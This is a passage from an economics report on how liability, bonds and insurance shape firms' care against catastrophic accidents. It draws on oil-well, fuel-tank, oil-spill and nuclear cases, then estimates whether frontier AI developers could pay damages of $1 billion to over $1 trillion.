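In the containment example, the threshold is $30 billion. If the chance of an accident is 1 percent, a firm with just under $30 billion expects to lose about $300 million, so it goes ahead with any project worth more than that, even though the expected harm is $1 billion. If the projects that such firms would choose are worth less than $1 billion on average, the regulator should keep out every firm with less than $30 billion. That minimum is higher than the $20 billion of damage that a properly equipped plant could do.

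Full insurance could achieve the same care without excluding those firms. An insurer that could see the containment system would cut the premium from $1 billion to $200 million, and any firm that could pay $100 million for the system would build it.

### Making the lender pay

Banks already look closely at the firms they lend to, and they usually have more money than those firms. Since 1980, a US law called CERCLA has let the government recover hazardous waste cleanup costs from a site's owners and operators, and courts have sometimes counted banks among them. In a 1986 case, a bank became liable after buying a polluted property at its own foreclosure sale. In the Fleet Factors case of 1990, an appeals court went further and held that a lender could be liable if its role in a firm's financial management gave it the ability to influence how the firm handled waste. The judge expected lenders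 to respond by investigating their borrowers' waste systems and insisting on better ones.

Boyer and Laffont (1994), in *Environmental Risks and Bank Liability*, find that this reasoning holds if the bank can see everything the firm does. In their model, the firm has no money of its own, and an accident causes more harm than the firm's profits can cover. A bank that controls the firm but isn't liable has no reason to make it buy insurance, because the bank gains when victims bear the loss. Such a bank also lends too often and may not require enough care. If the bank is liable for all the harm, it requires efficient care and finances only the projects that should go ahead.

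Making a bank liable for all the harm a borrower does can reduce lending too far when the bank can't fully observe the borrower. Suppose a project would earn $12 million after all its other costs and do $10 million of expected harm, so society would gain $2 million. If the firm can hide part of its earnings and the bank can collect only $8 million, the bank won't lend if it is liable for all the harm.

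*How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (Pitchford 1995) shows that full lender liability can also make accidents more likely when the firm could be judgment-proof. Competing lenders need to recover the expected cost of their liability. They can't collect it after an accident, when the firm's money has gone to victims, so they charge the firm more when no accident happens. The firm then has less to lose from an accident and takes less care.

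For example, a firm with $4 billion at stake and no lender liability spends $23.5 million to prevent the $100 billion accident, which leaves a 1.25 percent chance of one. If its lender is liable for the other $96 billion and can't see the firm's precautions, the lender has to charge the firm about $1.96 billion. That leaves the firm with about $2.04 billion to lose, less than the $2.5 billion it needs at stake before any precaution is worthwhile. It therefore spends nothing, and the chance of an accident rises to 2 percent. The charge still stops the firm from taking on projects worth less than the harm they would cause.

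In Pitchford's model, partial lender liability works best because it encourages owners to put more of their own money into the firm, giving the firm more to lose, without raising the lender's charge too much. Shavell explains that a minimum equity requirement works equally well because it directly requires owners to put in the money.

These results depend on competition between lenders. Balkenborg (1997), in *Bargaining power and the impact of lender liability for environmental damages*, finds that when the lender has most of the bargaining power, making it liable too is better than leaving the firm solely liable. The best liability is often greater than the harm. In a reply to comments on the 1995 article, Pitchford (2001) accepts that rich and powerful creditors reduce the perverse effect.

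A powerful lender already takes most of the project's profits, so if the firm has no money and the lender can't observe its precautions, the lender has to reward it for avoiding an accident. Suppose an accident would do $100 million of damage, and a $1 million precaution cuts the chance of it from 30 percent to 10 percent. The reward has to be at least $5 million, because the precaution raises the firm's chance of getting it by only 20 percentage points. With the precaution, the firm avoids an accident 90 percent of the time, so the lender expects to pay $4.5 million. If the lender is liable for all the harm, the reward is worth paying because it saves $20 million in expected damages.

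But the lender now pays $14.5 million for a project that costs society only $11 million, including $10 million in expected harm. The extra $3.5 million is the firm's profit on the reward. A fully liable lender would therefore refuse to finance a project worth $13 million, even though it should go ahead. If the lender were liable for only $65 million, it would still pay for care, and its costs would equal the $11 million cost to society, so it would also make the right choice about lending.

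If the same $1 million precaution instead cuts the chance of an accident from 10 percent to 5 percent, it is still worth taking, because it prevents $5 million of expected harm. But the reward has to be $20 million, which the lender would pay 95 percent of the time, at an expected cost of $19 million. A fully liable lender would rather accept the higher risk. A court would have to hold it liable for more than $380 million, nearly four times the harm, to make it pay for care, and that would stop many good projects from getting a loan. Boyer and Laffont therefore conclude that full liability blocks too many projects and still leaves care too low in some that go ahead. They suggest that the government could combine punitive liability with a subsidy for the investment when partial liability can't solve both problems.

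The problem is worse for rare catastrophes. If a $20 million precaution cuts the chance of the $100 billion accident from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent, the reward for avoiding an accident has to be $20 billion. A firm with $20 billion of its own at stake would take the same precaution without a reward. A lender that can't see what the firm does is therefore a poor substitute for a bond against this kind of accident.

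Hiriart and Martimort (2005), in *The Benefits of Extended Liability*, add a regulator that can reward the firm for avoiding an accident and fine it for having one. If the regulator could also control the firm's contracts with its lender, parent company or customers, there would be no need to make these partners liable. In practice, it often can't find all the contracts. A partner with most of the bargaining power can then take back part of the reward by paying the firm less when no accident happens, which weakens the incentive the regulator intended. The regulator has to respond with larger fines, and because the firm has no money, the partner pays them.

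A richer partner can pay a larger fine. Within a range of wealth, care rises with the partner's wealth, up to the level the regulator could have achieved by controlling the contract. But if the firm has most of the bargaining power, the partner's wealth makes no difference. This suggests that extending liability to a rich parent company that dictates terms to its subsidiary is more useful than extending it to a bank competing for customers.

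Lenders may also avoid liability by monitoring borrowers less. After the Fleet Factors decision, a bank that monitored a borrower closely risked becoming liable for the borrower's pollution, so the rule could discourage the supervision it was meant to encourage. Firms can also borrow from many bondholders, who would be expensive for victims to sue.

### Whether insurers reduce harm in practice

Economic theory shows that insurance can make a firm more or less careful, and legal scholars have argued about which is more common. In a 2012 article, Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue compared insurers to regulators, because insurers must estimate risks and decide which safety measures are worthwhile. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that insurers' ability to act as regulators is limited. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, sets out both sides' examples and tries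 to explain when each side is right.

Ben-Shahar and Logue point to insurers that have enforced private safety codes, audited their clients' risk management, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter regulation. Abraham and Schwarcz point to insurers that have failed to control moral hazard or coordinate with each other, and to some that have underpriced risks to win customers. Insurers have also encouraged clients to avoid liability by complying superficially or hiding information.

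Trout describes insurance as having a net regulatory effect when the insurer's efforts to reduce losses outweigh the moral hazard. The running example gives a rough test of this for compulsory full cover. Suppose the insurer cuts the premium by only 10 cents for every dollar of expected harm a precaution prevents, because it doesn't see most of what the firm does. The firm then takes the same precautions as an uninsured firm with $10 billion at stake. A firm with $50 billion would become less careful once insured, unless the insurer cut the premium by at least 50 cents per dollar. Insurance can't make a firm with less than $2.5 billion less careful, because such a firm takes no precautions when uninsured.

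Insurers don't need to be especially good at judging precautions to improve the behaviour of a firm that has very little to lose. Trout similarly argues that insurance has more potential where firms' incentives were already badly distorted, and expects the greatest benefit for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the firm's customers. Unlike customers, these people can't influence the firm by refusing to buy a dangerous product.

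Each of the insurer's tools has weaknesses. A deductible can't exceed what the firm can pay. To base premiums on risk, the insurer must know which precautions work, and there may be few past catastrophes to learn from. An insurer can make safety standards a condition of cover, but if it can check only the written procedures, the firm may spend its money on paperwork instead of precautions. The threat of a refused claim deters a judgment-proof firm only as much as the threat of losing its own assets.

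Competition between insurers can also weaken these tools. An insurer that pays for safety research bears the whole cost, but its rivals' clients can use the results. If an insurer demands expensive precautions, clients may move to a less strict one. If insurers cut their premiums below the expected harm to win business, firms will take on projects that should not go ahead, even if careful clients still get the right discount.

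## What oil wells, fuel tanks and nuclear plants show

Testing this theory requires firms whose exposure to liability changes while the rest of their business stays much the same. Comparing rich firms with poor ones can't isolate the effect of liability, because they also differ in age, equipment and staff. The best evidence comes from a few American laws and court rulings that suddenly changed how much some firms could lose. Nearly all of this evidence concerns ordinary pollution, with damage in the thousands or millions of dollars.

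### Texas requires every oil producer to post a bond

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its operator should plug it, because an unplugged well can leak methane and contaminate groundwater. If the operator goes bankrupt or abandons it first, the well becomes an orphan, and the state has to plug it.

In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas producer to post an insurance-backed bond or something equivalent. Since 1991 it had required this of only some producers. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses state records to study the law's effects. Most of the 8,235 producers in the records were tiny. A fifth had revenue below about $27,000 a year and four fifths below about $1.05 million, while the largest took in $2.3 billion. According to *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019), a summary of the study, the price of cover depended on a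 firm's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage. Firms that had been relying on bankruptcy therefore faced the highest prices.

The rule took effect in March 2002, but each firm had to comply only from the month when it next renewed its annual licence. The Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas in Texas, assigns the renewal months, and firms can't change them. For a year, some firms needed bonds while similar firms did not, so Boomhower could compare their output in the same month and at the same oil price. Texas is also a good place for the test because the state's claims on an insolvent producer rank ahead of those of secured lenders. Producers therefore couldn't shield their assets by borrowing against them, the way New York's taxi owners did.

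The rule raised the share of producers leaving the industry that year by about 5 to 7 percentage points, from a base of roughly 10 percent. The smallest firms were the most likely to leave. In the table, each year runs from March to the following February.

| Size of producer | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002, as the rule took effect | Left in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
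| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Third fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Among producers of all sizes, 3 to 6 percent left each year from 2003 to 2009, compared with 7 to 9 percent a year before the rule. Some of the firms that left in 2002 may have been about to close anyway, and rising oil prices probably helped the rest stay in business.

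Among the smallest four fifths of firms, output fell by about 5 percent when the bond requirement began to apply to them. The same comparison for the surrounding years shows a drop of about 1 percent, which could have been chance. Much of the lost output moved to other firms. The smallest three fifths of producers transferred 15.6 percent of their leases to new operators that year, compared with 9 percent in adjacent years, and the transfers were concentrated in the weeks around each firm's deadline. The increase was larger for their more productive leases, from 3.9 percent to 12.8 percent. Most of the production went to larger firms with better environmental records, but some high-cost production stopped. Boomhower thinks this production may have cost society more than it was worth. If so, the bond prevented some of the projects that judgment-proof firms take on but shouldn't.

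Before the rule, firms leaving the industry left behind about 0.08 orphan wells for each lease they had operated, compared with about 0.025 for firms that left after posting bonds. New orphan wells across the state fell from about 16 a month to about 3, and smaller firms accounted for nearly all of the drop. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter overall and by a third among smaller firms. Blowouts, in which a crew loses control of the pressure in a well, fell by 69 percent per active drilling rig.

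Boomhower values the damage from an orphan well at about $120,000, of which $109,000 is the risk to groundwater. At that value, 13 fewer orphan wells a month would be worth about $19 million a year. He warns that the estimate depends on many strong assumptions.

These results support bonding, but they don't show that any particular firm became more careful. The firms with the worst records left the market, so the averages would have improved even if every remaining firm had carried on as before. Removing a careless operator may be as good for the public as reforming it, but the difference matters for the theory of precaution, which centrally predicts that the same firm will take more care when it has more to lose.

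Orphan wells also differ somewhat from the accidents in the theory, because an operator decides whether to abandon a well, and the bond pays for the plugging if it does. Blowouts are closer to those accidents, but the data on them are weaker. Half the blowout records had no permit number, so Boomhower relied on statewide totals, which don't show whether the improvement came from small firms. He also dates the fall in blowouts and violations from June 2001, nine months before the first firm needed a bond. Firms may have improved early to get cheaper cover, but any other change in 2001 would look the same in the data.

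To check for other causes, Boomhower reviewed the other rules that Texas changed in 2001 and 2002 and found them mostly procedural. He also compared Texas with Louisiana, which had no such reform, and found about the same effect on exits. The estimated fall in blowouts was smaller in this comparison, at 51 percent instead of 66 percent, so a wider trend may explain some of the original fall. Louisiana's production data were too coarse for a precise estimate of the effect on output, and the result was consistent with anything from a 17 percent fall to a 3 percent rise.

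Some firms may also have left because bonds were scarce, not because the firms were especially dangerous. In 2003, the Texas House Research Organization, which analyses bills for state legislators, summarised the case for loosening the rule. Supporters said that many small producers could not get bonds at a reasonable price, and they linked the problem to the insurance market after September 11, 2001.

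### Moving the hazard to a smaller firm

Under the Texas rule, leases moved from small firms to larger ones, though wells usually move the other way as they age. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. In a typical year, 8 percent of the wells changed operators. Wells with little revenue left were more likely to change operators, and the buyer was usually smaller than the seller.

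A sale like this can be good for everyone, because a small firm with low running costs may keep a well going profitably after a large firm would have closed it. But the seller may also want to pass the plugging bill to a company that will never pay it. To tell these motives apart, Armitage and colleagues looked at what happened after the sale. *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that wells that had changed hands produced about as much as other wells. Once they stopped producing, though, they were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years after the sale. The gap was widest for wells that went from one small firm to another, which were about 13 points less likely to be plugged than wells that stayed with a large firm.

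The findings fit both motives. Wells sold to small firms produced less but were more likely to stay in production, as they would if the buyers had lower costs. Sellers may also have chosen to sell wells that were expensive to plug, in which case some of the gap would have appeared without any sale. Even so, the pattern is hard to explain if buyers expect to pay the full plugging cost. It comes from four states that together produce about 45 percent of US oil and gas.

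*Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) examines the same motive in work that makes people ill. A large company can give a dangerous task to a small separate company, which may have no assets or may no longer exist by the time a worker falls ill and sues. If companies do this, the number of small firms should have grown fastest in hazardous industries after courts began to impose more liability in the early 1970s. Ringleb and Wiggins found that pattern and used it to estimate that avoiding liability added 20 percent to the number of small corporations.

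That estimate is less secure than the Texas results. Ringleb and Wiggins counted companies, not illnesses or safety measures, so they could not show that the new firms took less care. The number of small firms may also have grown for reasons other than avoiding lawsuits. Hamilton (2000) showed in a theoretical model that greater product liability can attract small, high-cost firms when competition is imperfect and average damage rises with the industry's output.

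### Fuel tanks and factories

Michigan, Illinois and Indiana were among the states with public funds that paid for leaks from underground fuel tanks. Michigan later closed its fund, and owners there had to turn to private insurers, who charged more for tanks that were likely to leak.

Yin, Kunreuther and White (2009), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, used the change to test whether the price of cover affects the number of leaks. They found that switching from a state fund to private insurance reduced costly leaks by more than 20 percent. In one state, the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved more than $400 million, or roughly $130,000 a leak. Leaks fell because owners closed or replaced old tanks before they failed.

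This is the best evidence that insurance can reduce accidents, but it comes from a case that suits insurers. They can easily check a tank's age and construction, and can learn from thousands of past leaks which tanks are dangerous. Differences in reporting could also explain part of the result. An owner who finds a leak has reason to report it when a state fund pays for the clean-up, but one with a private policy may worry that reporting it will raise the next premium. Yin and colleagues compared two ways of paying for leaks that both protected the owner from most of the bill, so their result is about whether premiums follow risk. It doesn't show how much safer owners would be with more of their own money at stake.

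A Supreme Court ruling provides a more direct test of the effect of liability exposure. Before 1998, appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay to clean up its subsidiary's pollution. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court adopted a standard that protected parents more than some of those courts had. The ruling reduced the potential liability of parents in those courts' jurisdictions, while parents elsewhere already had the protection.

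Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared the two groups before and after the ruling. Toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 percent at plants whose parents gained protection. Akey and Appel found that these plants spent less on controlling pollution. The plants didn't produce more, and there was no sign that companies moved production between plants. In *Discussion*, a commentary on a draft of the paper, Sussman (2019) reports that production-related pollution control fell by 15 to 17 percent and calls the study's execution careful.

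The increase came mainly from subsidiaries that were less able to pay their own debts. This is consistent with an effect of parent liability, which makes no difference if the subsidiary can pay for everything itself. It also makes other explanations less likely, since a general loosening of environmental standards would have affected solvent subsidiaries too.

Unlike the Texas study, this one follows existing plants, so it comes closer to showing that the same firm takes less care when its owner has less to lose. But plants report their own emissions, and nobody knows how many dollars of exposure the ruling removed, so the 5 to 9 percent figure can't be used to estimate the effect of a bond of a given size. A parent can still be liable if it runs the polluting site itself, so some parents may have stopped supervising their subsidiaries' waste to avoid that liability, which would have raised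 emissions for a somewhat different reason.

### Bonds and the cost of clean-up

Although bonds seem to work, most American oil and gas regulators hold far less money than clean-up would cost. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported in 2019 that bonds for wells on federal land averaged $2,122 a well, slightly less than ten years earlier even before adjusting for inflation. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that campaigns against wasteful spending, cites official estimates that cleaning up a federal well costs between $35,000 and $200,000, averaging $71,000. GAO also found that in June 2023 the government held about $3.5 billion in supplemental bonds to cover offshore clean-up costs of $40 billion to $70 billion.

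| Sites | Bonds held | Estimated clean-up cost | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas wells on federal land | $2,122 a well (2018) | $71,000 a well | 3% |
| Offshore oil and gas | $3.5 billion (June 2023) | $40–70 billion | 5–9% |
| Pennsylvania surface coal mines, from Boyd's figures | $730 an acre (mid-1980s) | $6,200 an acre | 12% |

In 2024 the Bureau of Land Management, which manages the onshore wells, raised its minimum bond from $10,000 to $150,000 for a single lease, and from $25,000 to $500,000 for all of an operator's leases in one state. The old statewide bond would have covered about a third of the cost of cleaning up one average well, however many wells the operator had, and the new one would cover seven wells. Operators haven't yet had to meet the new statewide minimum because the Bureau extended the deadline to June 2027, according to its *BLM extends regulatory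 deadlines for oil and gas leases*.

The new minimums may never take full effect. The Bureau of Land Management's *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026), a rule proposed in June, would restore the old amounts. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government, notes that small operators had worried about the higher amounts. The Bureau argues that high bonds tie up capital and discourage drilling, and that it can still raise a bond when a review finds that an operator is risky. Its current policy requires a bond for the full liability from any operator with more than half its wells idle. But by the time a review finds that most of an operator's wells are idle, the operator has little income left to pay for a larger bond.

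Bond requirements vary widely among states. *Managing Environmental Liability*, a study of 13 state agencies, found that 11 required bonds smaller than the average cost of plugging an orphan well. New Mexico now requires $150,000 for each well at high risk of abandonment, according to the Environmental Defense Fund article *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026). Cowan (2026) reports in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* that the state's bill for orphan wells has reached a record $202 million, partly because the wells are deeper and there are more of them. In 2003, a requirement that every producer have a bond sharply cut the number of new orphan wells, but the state has still inherited a large bill.

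The government relies heavily on former owners to pay for offshore clean-up. If the current owner can't pay to remove a platform, earlier owners are liable for obligations that arose before they sold. This should discourage large companies from selling old platforms to financially weak buyers. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management's *Risk Management and Financial Assurance for OCS Lease and Grant Obligations* (2026), a rule proposed in March, would waive supplemental bonds for a company if a former owner has a good enough credit rating. The agency expects its proposal to reduce the required cover by about $6.2 billion, nearly all of the $6.9 billion that a 2024 rule would have added.

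Former owners' liability is a safeguard, but some sites have no former owner. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management counts more than 30 bankruptcies among offshore companies since 2009 and says that losses have recently grown because of such sites. It also observes that larger companies often sell ageing sites to smaller, less experienced ones, so former owners' continuing liability has not stopped these sales.

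In the theory, deterrence depends on how a firm's exposure compares with the harm it could cause. These figures compare bonds with the cost of clean-up, so a shortfall in bonds isn't necessarily a shortfall in deterrence. Raimi and Cilento (2026), in *Costs and Benefits of Decommissioning Orphaned Oil and Gas Wells*, studied wells in six states that cost about $145 million to plug and restore, and estimated the benefits at only $30 million to $40 million, mostly in higher property values. If they are right, a bond for the full clean-up cost would exceed the harm from many wells, though not from the worst ones. They urge caution because the data are limited. Boomhower's much higher figure depends mainly on groundwater contamination, which he values at about $4.3 million per contaminated source, based on a survey of what Texas households would pay to prevent it.

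### Deepwater Horizon and the cap on oil-spill damages

In April 2010 a blowout at a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 made BP responsible for all the costs of removing the oil. It capped liability for other damage, such as lost income from fishing and tourism, at $75 million for an offshore facility. The cap has since risen with inflation to about $168 million.

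BP said soon after the spill that it wouldn't rely on the cap, and by early 2018 it had put the total cost at about $65 billion, including clean-up, compensation and penalties. That is more than 800 times the cap and more than 400 times $150 million, the most cover the law required for offshore platforms.

The cap mattered so little because a company can easily lose its protection. It doesn't apply if the spill resulted from gross negligence or from breaking a federal safety rule, and states can impose their own liability. For these reasons, some economists say the Act effectively removed the limits on liability. The cap also doesn't cover fines or criminal penalties. BP paid the bill from its own wealth, and the required financial assurance played almost no part. A company with $1 billion in assets would have faced the same claims and gone bankrupt, leaving most of the damage unpaid.

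The accident happened even though BP had tens of billions of dollars at stake. One case can't show whether a poorer company would have taken even less care, but the threat of large losses does little to encourage care if a firm's managers think an accident is nearly impossible.

### How the United States insures nuclear accidents

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private investment in nuclear power. Utilities did not want to build reactors if one accident could ruin them, so the Act capped their liability. In return, it required them to arrange money for victims in advance. As the first layer of this funding, each reactor site must carry $500 million of private insurance against harm to people and property outside the plant, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

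If the harm exceeds $500 million, the operators of every large reactor in the country share the excess equally, currently up to about $158 million for each reactor (Congressional Research Service, 2025). These payments are called retrospective premiums because operators pay them only after an accident. The pool has 95 reactors, including a retired one in California, so it could provide about $15 billion. A court may add a surcharge of up to 5 percent if the first two layers look too small, according to NRC's *Nuclear Insurance*.

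| Layer | Who pays | Current maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Individual insurance | The insurers of the site where the accident happens | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | Operators of all 95 reactors | $158 million per reactor, about $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge | Operators of all 95 reactors | $7.9 million per reactor, about $750 million in total |
| Further relief | Taxpayers or others, if Congress decides to act | No set amount |

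The insurance, the premiums and the surcharge total about $16.3 billion, and operators owe nothing beyond that. The law commits Congress to consider more help for victims but doesn't guarantee any. If claims are likely to use up more than 15 percent of the pool, a federal court must approve a plan for who gets paid first.

The system has hardly been tested. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, well within the first layer, and operators have never had to pay a retrospective premium.

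Critics see the cap as a subsidy that weakens the incentive to take care. Suppose an accident does $100 billion of damage outside the plant. An operator with one reactor would owe about $166 million in premiums and surcharge, less than 0.2 percent of the harm. It would also lose the reactor, which may be worth billions, so it has a strong reason to prevent a meltdown. But it loses the reactor whether the damage outside is $20 billion or $100 billion. If that damage will exceed the cap anyway, the operator gains nothing from better evacuation plans, just as the firm with a small bond had no reason to build a containment system.

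The size of the subsidy depends on the probability of an accident, which nobody knows well. In this example, about $84 billion of harm is uncovered. If each reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an accident each year, the expected uncovered harm is about $840,000 per reactor per year, or roughly a hundredth of a cent per kilowatt-hour for a large reactor. If the chance is 1 in a million, it is a tenth of that. So the subsidy may do little to make nuclear power look cheaper than it is. It could still greatly reduce the operator's care, because care depends on the share of the loss that the operator would bear.

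Defenders of the system point out that the pool gives operators a reason to worry about their competitors' safety. An operator that runs 20 reactors could owe about $3.3 billion after an accident at another company's plant. For the $100 billion accident, the operators of the other 94 reactors would together owe about $15.6 billion, which is nearly a hundred times what the careless operator owes for its own reactor but only 16 percent of the harm. Operators also know much more about running a reactor than an ordinary insurer does.

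American operators do watch one another. In 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each reactor. The pool was probably not the main reason. The retrospective premium was then only $5 million a reactor, and Congress did not raise it to $63 million until 1988. Three Mile Island had just turned the public against the whole industry, and another accident might have closed everyone's reactors. That shared danger would have existed without Price-Anderson. Each operator can also leave the inspecting to others, since the owner of a single reactor bears only about 1 percent of the pool's costs.

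Removing the cap wouldn't necessarily make operators pay for more of the harm either. Japan sets no limit on what its nuclear operators owe, but the company that ran the Fukushima plant couldn't pay for the 2011 disaster and needed support from the state. The American system at least collects money from companies that didn't have the accident.

### Disasters without a loss record

The Texas study was possible because the state's records contain more than 11,000 rule violations and more than 500 blowouts. The fuel-tank study drew on thousands of leaks. With this many events, researchers can detect a change of 20 or 30 percent within a few years.

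When a catastrophe has happened only once or never, researchers have no similar cases to count. Suppose each of 95 reactors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe accident each year, and a new rule cuts that chance in half. Researchers who compare the 20 years before the rule with the 20 years after should expect 0.19 accidents in the first period and 0.1 in the second. They have about a 75 percent chance of finding none in either period, and they would probably also find none if the rule did nothing. Countries also regulate reactors directly and in great detail, which makes the effect of liability even harder to isolate.

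Researchers could count smaller failures, such as violations or near misses, instead of catastrophes. That helps only if the same precautions prevent both. Better record-keeping might reduce violations without making a disaster less likely, and a company under pressure to report few incidents may leave some out.

The evidence also covers only a narrow range of stakes. Most of the Texas producers went from having very little to lose to having somewhat more. In the theory, this is the range where each extra dollar of exposure increases precaution the most, so a large effect there doesn't mean that raising a bond from $10 billion to $50 billion would also have a large effect. No country has tried a bond of that size, and no study has measured how a company behaves under one.

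Insurers face the same shortage of evidence. If an insurer rewarded the wrong precautions against a new kind of catastrophe, many years might pass before anyone found out.

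## How much AI developers could lose, and how much harm they could do

Frontier AI has no long loss record either, but researchers can compare what each developer could lose with the harm it might do. That comparison has changed quickly. In mid-2025, a large claim would probably have bankrupted Anthropic, then a start-up. A year later, Anthropic was one of the most cash-rich companies in the world.

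### A $20 billion test

In December 2025, Trout asked whether each leading developer could survive a sudden bill for $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are for a few billion dollars, and a few companies hold several such policies. American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion to support everything they insure.

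Trout concluded that Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would easily survive, because each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Most start-ups probably would not, because they owned mainly software and know-how, which might fetch little in a bankruptcy, and their staff could leave for rivals, since non-compete clauses are void in California. Anthropic and OpenAI might survive by raising more money, but only if the bill didn't deter investors. xAI looked safer because it had the backing of Elon Musk, the world's richest man, and controlled a large supercomputer.

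Trout's company figures date from mid-2025, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $2 billion. By the end of June 2026, it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash pile* (2026). In November it sold shares to the public and expected to receive about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The two sums total about $211 billion, before subtracting any cash it has spent since June. A $20 billion bill would be less than a tenth of that.

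OpenAI is in a weaker position. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). It had also just raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the first part of a round that may reach $20 billion, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* (2026). A $20 billion bill would use up that whole round and is about what OpenAI loses in six months. OpenAI could probably pay it, provided investors kept funding the company.

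The large technology groups still pass the test. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies that held more cash than Anthropic at the end of June. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon therefore held less, but their other assets and profits make $20 billion manageable. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which raised $85.7 billion when it went public in June (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

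The leading American developers could now probably all survive a $20 billion bill, but smaller developers might not. In mid-2025, Cohere had annualised revenue of about $100 million and Mistral about $30 million.

### Why victims can't collect a company's market value

Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion on its first day of trading, nearly ten times its cash. A company's market value is the price investors put on its shares and depends mostly on the profits they expect, but victims have a claim only on what the company itself owns, such as cash, chips, buildings and software.

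A developer could sell new shares to pay victims, but only after the accident, when the company may be worth much less. Suppose a developer is worth $1.5 trillion before an accident drives away customers and leads governments to restrict its models. Everything it owns, including its future business, is now worth $600 billion, and it owes victims $1 trillion. No investor would buy new shares, because the money would go to the victims. The victims could get at most the whole company, which would leave them $400 billion short.

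If an accident destroyed the company, its shareholders would lose their entire $1.5 trillion, far more than the cash on its balance sheet. Like the owner of a nuclear reactor, they therefore have a strong reason to avoid such an accident. But once the company is ruined, further harm doesn't add to their loss, and the loss depends on customers and governments blaming the right company.

Market value can also fall sharply without an accident. Shortly before Anthropic's share sale, some investors lowered their valuation of the company from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026), a Reuters story in the Arizona Daily Star. They did so after seeing some details of its finances.

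Even a developer's cash may not be available to compensate victims. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) adds that the company may owe another $150 billion to $175 billion under contracts without fixed amounts.

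If a developer went bankrupt, its suppliers could claim for their broken contracts alongside the victims. Suppose it had $200 billion left and owed $100 billion to victims and $300 billion to suppliers. If all claims were paid at the same rate, each would get 50 cents on the dollar, so victims would receive $50 billion. Suppliers could sell the computing power to someone else, so their claims would probably be much smaller than what the developer had agreed to spend, but they could still take a large part of the money.

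### Losses of $1 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion

A cyberattack that closes a chain of hospitals for weeks might cause a $1 billion loss. A long blackout across several states might cost $100 billion, and a pandemic caused by an engineered virus could cost well over $1 trillion. The table shows estimates of whether each developer could pay if a court held it liable for the whole loss.

| Developer | $1 billion | $100 billion | Above $1 trillion |
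|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Could pay | Could pay | Judgment-proof |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Meta | Could pay | Probably could pay | Judgment-proof |
| Anthropic | Could pay | Could pay now, but perhaps not once its cash is spent | Judgment-proof |
| SpaceX (including xAI) | Could pay | Uncertain | Judgment-proof |
| OpenAI | Could pay | Probably judgment-proof | Judgment-proof |
| Small start-ups | Probably judgment-proof | Judgment-proof | Judgment-proof |

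The threat of $1 billion in liability can deter the big developers much as it would any solvent firm. Anthropic, for example, has already settled a copyright case for $1.5 billion.

The entries for $100 billion are less certain because they depend on timing and on investors. Anthropic has the money today, but raised it to spend on computing. Meta would have to raise the cash, and in autumn 2026 it was already trying to raise up to $95 billion from shareholders. OpenAI would have to raise several times as much as it did in its latest funding round, just after a disaster.

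No developer could pay more than $1 trillion from the assets on its balance sheet. The richest groups have market values in the trillions, so they could also give victims shares. One of them might cover a claim slightly above $1 trillion this way if its business kept most of its value, but none could cover a claim for several trillion.

In the basic model, a developer that could lose $200 billion in a $1 trillion accident stops adding precautions once another dollar would prevent less than $5 of expected harm. A developer that could lose only $20 billion in the same accident stops at $50. The poorer developer can therefore release an AI model sooner and more cheaply, an advantage that small, judgment-proof firms also have in other dangerous industries.

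### Racing to be first

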